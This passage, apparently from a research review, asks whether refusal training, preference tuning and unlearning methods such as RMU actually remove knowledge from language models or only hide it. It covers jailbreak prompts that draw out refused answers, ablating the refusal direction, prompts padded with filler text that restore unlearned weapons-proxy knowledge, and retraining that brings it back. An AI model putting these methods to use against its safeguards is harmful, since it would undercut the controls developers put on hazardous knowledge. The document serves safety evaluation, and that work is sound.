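| Percentage of women | 10% | 100% | 7% |
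| Yearly income | 0% | 100% | 93% |

A probe on gemma-2-9b-it that predicts the percentage of women in an occupation mostly reads knowledge that the model states when asked. The result for substance abuse is more relevant, since the model refused to answer that question for every occupation.

Neither experiment took activations from a prompt that the model refuses. The first used a neutral sentence, "This document describes plumbers", which gives the model no reason to refuse. The second used the jailbreak prompts, which the model answers. The experiments therefore test whether a chat model still associates a figure with plumbers, but not whether it computes that figure while refusing to state it.

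Another difficulty is that the labels are the model's own answers, and the model may make some of them up on the spot. The researchers acknowledge that language models often answer the same question differently when the prompt changes. In the second experiment, probes on the jailbreak prompts usually did better than probes on the neutral sentence. They should have done about equally well if a jailbreak only revealed a figure the model had already encoded. With one jailbreak, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 for nearly every question. With the other, the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9. The 0.9 gain was for the average weight of people in an occupation, in gemma-2-2b-it. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the neutral sentence must have given almost no information about that answer.

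Shrivastava and Holtzman interpret these results in two ways. When reporting them, they say the models may be confabulating in response to the jailbreak. In their discussion, they call the improvement surprisingly small and suggest that jailbreaks bring out latent "beliefs". The second interpretation is reasonable for questions where the neutral sentence already gave a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9, but much less so for the rest. Comparing the answers that the two jailbreaks produce for the same entities would be a simple check. If two answers disagree, at least one of them was not already stored in the model.

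A model can give a consistent answer without having stored the figure. Its estimates of average IQ by country probably follow national wealth and schooling. A probe that read only wealth would then predict the estimates well, even if the model had never linked any country to an IQ. To test this, a researcher could first predict the refused figures from attributes that the model states freely, such as population for gemma-2-9b-it, and then measure how much the activations improve the prediction.

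Choosing the best layer inflates the weaker correlations. Suppose a fifth of the entities are held out, which would be 188 occupations and 44 countries. For occupations, a useless probe's correlation would have a standard error of about 0.07, and the best of 32 independent layers would average about 0.15. For countries, the standard error would be 0.15 and the best layer would average about 0.31. Inflation this large can't explain correlations of 0.7 or more, but it could explain many of the low ones.

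### Do the probes carry over from the base model?

Shrivastava and Holtzman repeated the procedure on the base versions of the three models to find out whether the readable information dates from pretraining. The base models answer the questions directly, so no jailbreak was needed. The researchers fitted probes to each base model's activations and answers, applied them unchanged to the corresponding chat model's activations, and compared the predictions with the chat model's jailbroken answers. On many questions, these probes did about as well as probes fitted to the chat model. Results were again best for countries.

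This is stronger evidence than a probe fitted to the chat model alone, which could find a new representation. The old probe works only if the chat model's activations still line up with the base model's. However, the paper treats the chat model's answers as the held-out set, which implies that the same entities appear in both fitting and testing. With only 939 occupations, a probe could partly memorise the base model's answer for each one, then succeed on the chat model wherever tuning had left that occupation's activation and answer roughly unchanged. Some information would still have persisted, but this would not show that a general direction for, say, IQ had survived. Testing the old probe on occupations left out of the fitting would distinguish memorised answers from a general direction.

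Transfer often failed for political figures and invented names. In many of these cases, the chat model's own probe had also done badly, so the failure is not evidence about tuning. Both models may have no stable answer, as expected for invented people and probably for many of the less famous politicians. A failure is informative when the chat model's own probe works and the probe transferred from the base model doesn't. Tuning may then have moved the representation, or it may have changed the answer. Comparing the transferred predictions with the base model's answers as well would help to separate these two explanations, because if the probe still predicts the old answers, the direction it reads is still there.

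### Does the model use what the probe reads?

The same researchers also asked the chat models to compare entities, for example by choosing which of two countries has more income inequality. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each type of entity and question, then used the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use for pairs of answers, to turn the choices into a score for each entity. For occupations, each one appears in about 32 comparisons, enough for a rough ranking.

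The scores often agreed with the probe's predictions. In gemma-2-9b-it, the rank correlation exceeded 0.7 for both the IQ and the percentage of women in different occupations, and results for countries were stronger on average. Shrivastava and Holtzman take this as evidence that the model actively uses the information. They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that recommends a less demanding degree to someone in an occupation it associates with low IQ.

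The comparison task is closer to a second way of asking the refused question than to a test of ordinary advice. Chat models typically refuse the comparison questions too, so the researchers used a jailbreak again. They left out invented names because the jailbreak didn't work on those comparisons. The agreement is only a correlation, taken at whichever layer gave the highest value. If the model rates occupations by prestige, its numerical estimates, its comparisons and the probe's predictions will all follow prestige, even if the model never uses the probe's direction. Showing that the model uses that direction would require intervening on it.

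Shrivastava and Holtzman are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. They describe the evidence for shared representations as preliminary and say that some attributes may have no linear representation at all. Their method covers only numerical answers, not instructions for a harmful task that a model refuses to give. They also tested only a few small models with two jailbreaks. They took only the most probable answer from each model, and a weighted average of likely answers might have given different labels.

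### What refusal looks like inside a model

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers usually find such a direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

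This direction seems to be largely a product of tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The chat model refused 98% of harmful prompts. Ablating its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but ablating the base model's direction only reduced it to 95%. Adding the chat model's direction made it refuse every harmless prompt, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%. But adding the base model's direction to a version with only supervised fine-tuning made that version refuse 85% of harmless prompts. The base model also refused 21% of harmful prompts, so some refusal existed before tuning.

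Because researchers compute the direction from harmful and harmless prompts, it could represent the harmfulness of the request or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell these apart in three chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. Chat models receive each request wrapped in special tokens, some of which come after the user's last word. The researchers compared the activation at the last token of the request with the activation at the last special token, just before the reply. They scored each activation h by

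s(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

where cos is the cosine similarity, μ_harmful is the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused, and μ_harmless is the average for harmless requests that it answered. Apart from the length of h, this is a linear probe with weights taken from the two averages.

The useful cases are the model's mistakes, where it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, such as a question about how to "strangle options" in finance. The average scores for these cases followed harmfulness at the end of the request, but followed the model's decision to refuse or answer at the last special token. Removing the special tokens after the request also reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B refused from 96% to 59%, which suggests that the model forms much of its refusal at those tokens.

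Zhao and colleagues then intervened on the two directions. They appended a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not, which suggests that the two directions have different functions. The intervention is better evidence than a probe score because it shows that the model's judgement of harm depends on the harmfulness direction.

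The separation is less clean for individual requests. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness score and tested it on harmful requests that the models had answered. It classified 94% of them as harmful in Llama-2-7B, but only 59% in Llama-3-8B and 55% in Qwen2-7B. The rest scored as harmless at the position where harmfulness is supposed to be readable. The models may have answered these because they did not represent them as harmful, or the classifier's threshold of zero may be wrong. The researchers call their result an existence proof and say that harmfulness and refusal may overlap in other ways. They also found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are much alike, so a single averaged harmfulness direction may miss some kinds of harm.

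In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on intermediate layers could distinguish prompts that call for refusal from ordinary ones before the model had produced any text. This worked in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Does this structure survive further training? Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed, and the researchers report similar results for the refusal scores. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, got a different result for refusal. They describe it with a cone, the set of all combinations α₁b₁ + … + αₖbₖ in which b₁ to bₖ are directions at right angles to each other and no α is negative. To measure how far fine-tuning moves these directions,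 they use

drift = 1 − (1/k)‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖∗

where B₀ and Bₜ hold the directions before and after, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The drift is 0 if the directions span the same space and 1 if the two spaces are at right angles. After fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 10 harmful examples, they found that the drift rose steadily and that harmful prompts activated the original directions less and less.

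The two results on harmfulness and refusal could both be right if fine-tuning mainly alters refusal and leaves harmfulness unchanged. But that does not explain why Zhao and colleagues also found stable refusal scores. Their score averages over all layers and depends only on which group an activation is closer to, so it could stay the same under a rotation that the drift measure detects.

### Why selective refusal requires a representation of the topic

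Since a model has to recognise a topic in order to refuse it selectively, some trace of the topic must stay in its activations. At the last layer, this trace must even be linearly readable. Suppose that the model opens every refusal with one token and every answer with another. Let u and c be the rows of the output matrix for these two tokens, and h the final activation before the reply. Leaving out rescaling,

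log [P(refusal) / P(answer)] = (u − c)·h

If the model picks the more probable token, it refuses exactly when (u − c)·h is positive, so the vector u − c is a linear probe that predicts every refusal correctly. If the model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 98% of harmless ones, the same probe distinguishes harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy. Further training of this kind cannot make the distinction unreadable without also making the model worse at refusing only harmful requests.

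However, this argument guarantees very little beyond the distinction itself. A model can refuse because of a word like "strangle" without representing anything more about the request, and a model that refused every question would not need to represent the topic at all. A model also does not need to represent a figure to withhold it. Whether withheld answers survive therefore has to be tested, and the results for countries and occupations are informative because refusal alone would not have produced them.

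### After preference tuning

Much of the discussion of preference tuning goes back to a 2024 case study in which Lee and colleagues used DPO to make a language model less toxic. According to Du and colleagues, DPO left the vectors that promote toxic text in place, and the model learned many small offsets, spread across the network, that bypass them. This is evidence that the capability survived in the parameters, but a probe reads activations, which the offsets change. A probe fitted before tuning could therefore detect much less afterwards, even if the old vectors are intact.

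Later work shows that the effect on probes depends on the tuning method. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) tuned three models of three to four billion parameters with six methods. Two were reinforcement learning methods: PPO, the usual choice for RLHF, and GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. The others were DPO, its relatives SimPO and ORPO, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad. They took the activations for the preferred answer, x_c, and the rejected answer, x_r, in each pair, then trained a probe to tell x_c − x_r from x_r − x_c.

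KTO and GRPO made preferences easier for probes to read, while PPO and SimPO left them about as readable as before. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in two of the three models. The drop under ORPO may reflect general damage, since the Llama model's average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. That explanation fits DPO less well, because the same model's score rose slightly, to 6.45. Sinha and colleagues attribute the drop to objectives that directly optimise the difference in probability between two answers. But SimPO also does this, on the same data as DPO, and did not have the same effect.

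Sinha and colleagues also describe DPO as rotating features that the tuned model shares with the original. That can't be the full explanation if all the features rotate together. If tuning replaces every activation h with Qh, where Q is a rotation, a new probe with weights Qw makes exactly the same predictions as the old probe did on h with weights w. Since they fitted a new probe to each model, the features must have turned relative to one another, or some information must have become weaker. A fixed probe, by contrast, could fail after a simple rotation that destroyed no information.

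These probes detect which of two finished answers people prefer, not a suppressed tendency to write the rejected kind. A model can recognise that kind of answer without being inclined to write it. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that probes can also read preferences in pretrained models, so the signal doesn't depend on preference tuning. Accuracy depended mainly on the dataset, ranging from about 75–80% on one set of comparisons to 58–62% on another. Human annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time on the second set, so there may be little more for a probe to find there. Sinha and colleagues started from public chat models that had already had instruction tuning, so their "before" models are a poor stand-in for base models.

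Very few studies apply the same probe before and after RLHF. The closest is the comparison by Du and colleagues, who also looked at whether models represent statements as true or false. They used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as the weights of a probe. They fitted the probe on five sets of statements, covering subjects such as inventors and chemical symbols, and tested it on a sixth. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model's probe was between 81% and 99% accurate, always within 3.8 percentage points of the chat model's own probe. It was slightly better on three sets and slightly worse on the other three. Adding the base model's difference vector to the chat model's activations changed the chat model's true/false answers about as effectively as adding the chat model's own vector.

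Unlike the transfer test on refused figures, this one used different statements for fitting and testing, so memorised answers can't explain the result. But the chat model had been through several stages of tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference tuning. Du and colleagues did include a model with only supervised fine-tuning, but a different developer had trained it on different data. The statements were also an easy case, because developers want a chat model to know which country a city is in. Training doesn't discourage that knowledge the way it discourages an opinion that the judges consistently mark down.

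## Does RMU remove the knowledge it targets?

RMU deliberately changes a model's activations, whereas refusal training and preference tuning change them only as a side effect, because their losses depend only on the model's outputs. After RMU, linear probes can read almost nothing about the answers to questions on the forgotten topic, which contradicts the common claim that RMU leaves its target linearly recoverable. However, most of the knowledge is still in the model's parameters, and tests that don't use probes can detect it.

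### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and a benchmark for testing it, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The benchmark has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, each with four options. They test knowledge that is related to dangerous information but safe to publish. The developer doesn't train on these questions. The forget set consists of research papers for biology and text from GitHub for cybersecurity, and the retain set is text from Wikipedia.

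Training begins with two identical copies of the model, one of which stays frozen while the other learns. The developer also draws a vector u with random entries between 0 and 1, and rescales it to length one. The forget loss is the average, over the tokens of the forget set, of

‖h − cu‖²

where h is the learning copy's activation at a chosen layer ℓ and c is a constant that sets the length of the target. Minimising this loss moves every forget-set activation towards the same random vector. The retain loss is the average, over the tokens of the retain set, of

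‖h − h₀‖²

where h₀ is the frozen copy's activation for the same token. This term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. The full loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss.

For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 32 layers, Li and colleagues set ℓ to 7, c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. They found that updating three layers, 5 to 7, was enough, and they changed only the MLPs in those layers. The other 29 layers kept their original parameters. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would give 25% on either set. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

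The first version of the paper described a precursor called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), which steered the activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues later found that the direction didn't matter and that CUT worked by making the activations longer. They replaced the novice direction with a random vector of the same length and renamed the method RMU. The accuracy figures and the paper's probe results are for RMU.

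The vector u stays fixed throughout training, so RMU adds nearly the same noise to every text about the forgotten topic. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that drawing a new vector at every step would pull the activations in unrelated directions and leave them roughly where they started, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. That holds for vectors drawn evenly from all directions, but the entries of RMU's vector are all positive, so two separate draws have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 and would still pull the activations in broadly the same direction.

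### Why the topic stays readable

As with selective refusal, the model has to recognise the topic, and Zephyr-7B must do so by layer 7. The redirection then makes the topic easier for a probe to detect. If the forget loss reached zero, every activation h on forget-set text would satisfy u·h = c, and a linear probe with weights u could detect the topic if ordinary text gave clearly different values. Li and colleagues' measurements on Yi-34B, a larger model, suggest that activations on the two kinds of text separate. After about 200 training steps, the norms of activations on forget-set text became far larger, while those on general biology and computing text stayed about the same as in the original model.

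RMU distinguishes the knowledge it targets from related knowledge fairly crudely. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is no better than guessing, and on computer security from 65.0% to 45.0%. The drop in college biology was much smaller, from 68.1% to 63.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the retain set, which was general Wikipedia text and gave the model little information about which parts of biology to keep. They had collected retain sets on biology and computer security but found that RMU worked better without them, because training on similar material brought back some of what the model was supposed to lose.

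Single words can also trigger the redirection. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compare unlearning to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger, in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They argue that training teaches the model to associate tokens from the forget set with the target vector. They found that one such token in an otherwise ordinary question could disrupt the model's behaviour.

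A probe that detects the topic in an RMU model would therefore show only that the redirection works, not that the answers survive.

### What linear probes find

The forget loss gives a reason to expect that the answers will be hard to read. If m is the average forget-set activation at layer ℓ, the loss splits into two parts:

average of ‖h − cu‖² = ‖m − cu‖² + average of ‖h − m‖²

The first part is the squared distance from the average activation to the target. The second is the variance of the activations around their average. A probe depends on that variance because it can separate answers only by differences between activations. If training brought the loss to zero, every token of every forget-set text would have the same activation at layer ℓ. Later layers receive all their input from layer ℓ, so they could not distinguish one question from another.

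Li and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear probe with four classes, one for each answer option. They trained it on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, tested it on the other half, and repeated this at every layer. The probes scored only slightly above chance in both subjects and in models of different sizes.

"Slightly above chance" may mean no signal. The biology probes were tested on half of the questions, about 637, so the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If probes on 32 independent layers were all guessing, the best would average about 28.5%, compared with 25% for a single probe. The probes could also have missed a weak signal, since they had only about 637 training examples for activations with 4,096 entries. A useful check is to fit the same kind of probe to the original model, where the answers should be readable.

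In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) fitted probes at different layers of the original Zephyr-7B and its unlearned versions. The probes recovered no meaningful information after RMU. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result, but both groups used the same benchmark and model, so the result is less independent than a test on new questions would have been.

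Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, got a similar result without fitting a probe. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers. At each layer, they took the highest-scoring of the four option letters as the answer. In the original Zephyr-7B, this method could read correct answers from layer 19. After RMU, its accuracy was close to chance throughout the network.

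All three results contradict the claim that RMU leaves its target knowledge linearly recoverable. The mistaken claim may come from work on other methods. Łucki and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which probes recovered knowledge equally well from an original model and an unlearned one, but that study used a different kind of unlearning, aimed at the Harry Potter books. A more powerful trained decoder might also find more than a linear probe does.

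### Answers that RMU doesn't fully suppress

Jang and colleagues also found signs that RMU works better on some questions than on others. The unlearned Zephyr-7B replied with a valid option letter to only 37% of the biology questions, and with something else, such as gibberish, to the rest. Its highest-scoring letter was correct for 39% of the questions with a valid reply and for 25% of the others, the rate expected from guessing.

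The 39% is based on about 470 questions, so it is seven standard errors above chance and can't be luck. The redirection probably affects most questions strongly and the rest only partly. But even on the questions with valid replies, accuracy was well below the original model's 66.5% on the whole set. These questions may also differ in difficulty from the rest, since the model's replies determined the grouping.

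A probe's average accuracy over all the questions could hide readable answers in the smaller group. The model's overall accuracy was about 30%, and a probe that read the answers only where the model could still give them would score about the same. Fitting and testing probes on each group separately would show whether the answers are readable where RMU is weaker.

### A failed probe can be a matter of the prompt

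Jang and colleagues applied the same tests to ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), another unlearning method. On ordinary prompts, ELM seemed to work about as well as RMU. After ELM, Zephyr-7B answered about 30% of the biology questions correctly and replied with a valid letter more than 90% of the time. The researchers then put irrelevant filler text in front of the questions. With one kind of filler, accuracy rose to 57.3%, and linear probes could also read the answers.

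The filler contained no biology, and the parameters and questions were unchanged, so the ELM model had kept much of the knowledge. Tests with ordinary prompts did not reveal it because the model did not produce the answers in a readable form. The effect also appeared when Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were unlearned with ELM: the models reached 47% to 59% accuracy with the same filler.

RMU did not show this weakness. Jang and colleagues tried more than a dozen variations of the prompts, including translations, rewordings and several kinds of filler, and the RMU model's accuracy stayed between 27% and 33%. They conclude that RMU removes knowledge more robustly than ELM. Their results do show that RMU is harder to get around by changing the prompt, but after the ELM result, the failure of probes on RMU models can't count as proof of removal.

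### Removing the noise

RMU adds nearly the same vector to every text about the forgotten topic, so the noise this creates should lie mostly along one direction, and ablating that direction should remove it. Arditi and Chughtai tested this in 2024 on the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. They found that RMU adds a lot of noise to the residual stream when a question is about the forgotten topic, and that the model writes coherently again once the noise is removed. Łucki and colleagues measured accuracy on the biology questions at 64.4% for the original model, 29.9% for the RMU model, and 54.2% for the RMU model after this ablation, so the ablation recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy. On the cybersecurity questions, it recovered only about 45%.

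The accuracy that the ablation didn't recover might reflect knowledge that RMU destroyed, or the ablation might not have removed all of the interference. A more thorough ablation by Łucki and colleagues favours the second explanation, at least for biology, where it raised accuracy to 64.7%, as high as in the original model. They give little weight to the cybersecurity results because the original model's accuracy was so low that small differences are unreliable.

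The ablation leaves the parameters unchanged and removes the same directions for every question, so it could not have supplied the correct answer to each one. The knowledge must have been in the unlearned model.

Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on two other versions of Zephyr-7B. They trained one with DPO to refuse questions on the forgotten topics. They trained the other with NPO (negative preference optimization), a related method that makes unwanted answers less probable. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, in percent:

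| | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| The model's own answers after ablation | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

Of these methods, RMU left the least information readable with the logit lens, but its effect was the easiest to undo with ablation. Low readability therefore did not mean that the knowledge was hard to restore. After DPO, the logit lens still revealed many of the answers that the model no longer gave, which fits the evidence on refusal training.

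### Why ablation succeeds where probes fail

Removing a vector restores answers that a probe can't find. This may seem odd, because adding the same vector to every activation doesn't hide anything from a linear probe, which only has to adjust its constant term. If an RMU model still computed the answers and only covered them with noise, the probes should have been able to read them.

A better explanation is that the noise prevents the model from computing the answers. RMU intervenes at layer 7, but the logit lens could read the original model's answers only from layer 19 onward, so the model probably does most of the computation between those layers. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers have difficulty processing activations that are too long. This is probably because attention modules and MLPs rescale their input to a standard length. If the noise is ten times as long as the useful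 part of an activation, rescaling shrinks the useful part to about a tenth of its normal size. Once ablation removes the noise, the later layers can compute the answer again, because RMU never changed their parameters.

An experiment in *Beyond forgetting* supports this explanation. Dang and colleagues changed the target for forget-set text from cu to h₀ + cu, the original activation plus a fixed random vector. A model that met this target perfectly would keep all its information about the question, but Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 25.6%. When they instead trained the model to remove each activation's component along a random direction, accuracy fell only to 50.2%.

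The direction of the added vector affects how the model behaves but barely affects how much it appears to forget. When Dang and colleagues used a direction associated with truthfulness, WMDP accuracy was 28.2%, about as low as with a random direction. Accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from 39.0% to 44.9%.

The success of ablation also shows that RMU doesn't collapse forget-set activations to a single point. If it did, no information about the question would get past layer 7, and removing the noise would not help. Later layers can use the variation that remains, but a linear probe can't read the answer from it at layer 7, because even the original model has probably not computed the answer by then.

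### How much of the recovered knowledge is sound?

A 2026 replication tested ablation on an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning had lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 73.2% to 28.0%, and ablation raised it to 53.9%, recovering 57% of the loss. Ablating random directions produced no significant recovery, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

The replication also examined the model's explanations for a small sample of its recovered answers. Only 40% gave sound reasons for the correct option. In another 23%, the model chose the correct letter but its explanation didn't support the choice, and the remaining 37% were contradictory or incoherent. For a variant of RMU, 47% of the explanations gave sound reasons.

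Some unsupported answers are expected on a test with four options. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, an accuracy of 53.9% means it knows about 38.5% of the answers and guesses another 15.4% correctly. About 29% of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses.

The contradictory explanations probably have a different cause. Among the questions that the RMU model answered correctly both with and without ablation, 37% of explanations were also contradictory, compared with about 7% for the original Llama model. RMU seems to have damaged the model's ability to explain its answers on this topic, even on questions it still answered correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy alone would not have shown this damage and would have overstated how much usable knowledge the ablation restored.

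The same work tested whether RMU is a form of refusal. Only the variant of RMU had a clear refusal direction. Ablating that direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%. It did not improve accuracy on the biology questions, and the results ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. At least in that variant, the mechanism that withholds biology knowledge is separate from the one that produces refusals.

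### Activations and weights

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that linear probes can recover information from a model's activations but are not powerful enough to detect it in the weights. They give RMU as an example because probes do poorly on RMU models even though jailbreaks can still get those models to answer.

They propose a stricter definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the model's parameters after its original training, and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the information only if

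I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. In other words, if the true answer had been different, the unlearned parameters should not be predictably different. The definition does not mention activations or outputs, so a model can fail it even if no probe can read the answer on any ordinary prompt.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test to approximate it. They split a set of unrelated facts into two groups, apply unlearning to both, retrain the model on one group, and test it on the other. Because the facts are independent, learning the first group should not help the model infer the second. If accuracy on the second group rises sharply, the retraining has exposed knowledge that was still in the parameters after unlearning.

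They applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B, with RMU and two other methods. The facts came from four sources: the years of historical events, MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and invented birthdays that they had first taught the model. They retrained each unlearned model and the original in the same way, then compared their accuracy. In every case where unlearning had done little damage to other abilities, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

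The 88% slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned model 62%, the ratio would be 89%, but it would be 82% after subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores. Deeb and Roger also report the best accuracy from several training settings, which they chose using the same held-out facts, but a control suggests that this had only a small effect. A model that had never learned the invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining, so neither the retraining nor the choice of settings can explain a near-complete recovery.

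RMU can ruin a model's general abilities before it removes the facts it targets. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retained subjects fell to the level of guessing, yet retraining still brought back much of the knowledge of the dates. The retain loss, which limits how much RMU can change the model, therefore doesn't fully explain why the knowledge remains.

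Other experiments with further training also suggest that the knowledge remains in the model. Li and colleagues reported that training on the cybersecurity forget set restored performance on the WMDP questions. Their result is weaker evidence because it comes from the first version of the method and the forget set could have retaught some of the answers. The 2026 replication avoided the second problem by training on data unrelated to biology. The RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original 73.2%, while its MMLU accuracy fell slightly.

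Li and colleagues first take the failure of the probes as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. Later in the paper, they say that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. Later evidence supports the second view. Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that users can reach only through a company's servers, where outsiders can't alter the activations or parameters. Hidden knowledge is less of a risk in that setting than in a model that anyone can download.

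Deeb and Roger's test can show that knowledge remains but can't prove that it is gone, because retraining on some facts might not expose the others if an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the network. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by teaching a model invented birthdays in its lower layers, then training only the upper layers to suppress some of them while keeping the rest. This reduced accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 32%, and retraining raised it to 92%. They caution that it is unclear how well this result would carry over to knowledge hidden in more natural ways.

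## What do other unlearning methods leave in the hidden states?

RMU is unusual in setting a target for the activations. Most unlearning methods compute their loss from the model's output probabilities alone. Gradient difference (GradDiff), for example, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent by itself soon ruins a model, because it pushes just as hard on answers that are already very improbable. Their alternative, NPO, minimises the average of

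(2/β) log(1 + r^β), with r = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability of a forget-set answer y given its question x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability before unlearning, and β is a constant. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it is 0.18 once the probability of the whole answer has fallen by a factor of ten billion. That sounds extreme, but in an answer of 20 tokens, each token's probability only has to fall to about a third of its old value. SimNPO is a variant that drops the comparison with π₀ and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer.

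Gradients from these losses do reach the earlier layers, but any change that makes the answer improbable will satisfy the loss, even one confined to the last few layers. Under NPO, the gradients in every layer shrink once the answer is improbable. The forgetting can be very superficial. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked several unlearned models for the name of an invented author, Hina Ameen, whom they were supposed to have forgotten. The NPO model replied "HinaAmeen", without the space, and the SimNPO model gave the correct name in a reworded sentence.

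### The model that forgot Harry Potter

Early probe evidence on unlearning comes from a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic words replaced terms specific to the books. They tested only the model's outputs, checking, for example, that it no longer gave a high probability to "magic" after "Harry Potter studies". They released the model so that others could look for remaining knowledge.

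In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions, each with a correct answer and a false one, and fitted a linear probe at every layer to pick the correct answer. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. On hard questions, where the false answer was more plausible and closer to the world of the books, they were slightly less accurate on the unlearned model. In both cases, the probes were more accurate than the original model's own answers. Probes fitted without labels were less stable across the unlearned model's layers and gave no clear result on the hard questions.

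This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because the probes were reading knowledge that the model still used. The model scored 77% lower than the original on the completion test that Eldan and Russinovich had used, but it did almost as well as the original on two-option questions and better than the original on questions that called for a short written answer. Lynch and colleagues suggest that this is because the training taught the model to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary, which it doesn't need when choosing between A and B.

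The easy questions also lack a baseline. If the false answer has little to do with Harry Potter, a model could reject it with only a vague impression of the books. The hard questions are a better test of detailed knowledge, and the probes showed a difference between the two models on those questions.

### Decoding answers from every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues tried to recover the answer itself instead of a choice between options. They froze each unlearned model and trained a separate decoder for each layer, which turns that layer's activations into token probabilities. If q is a question, a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of its true answer, and hₗ is the activation at layer ℓ, the decoder minimises

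−Σ log P(aₜ | hₗ(q, a₁…aₜ₋₁))

averaged over 80% of the forget set. The decoder then writes answers to the remaining 20%, one token at a time. The researchers did this on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | Material to recover | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | 400 answers about 20 invented authors | Share of replies that imply the true answer |
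| MUSE-News | LLaMA2-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | The continuations of 100 news articles, and short answers to 100 questions about the news | Word overlap with the true text |
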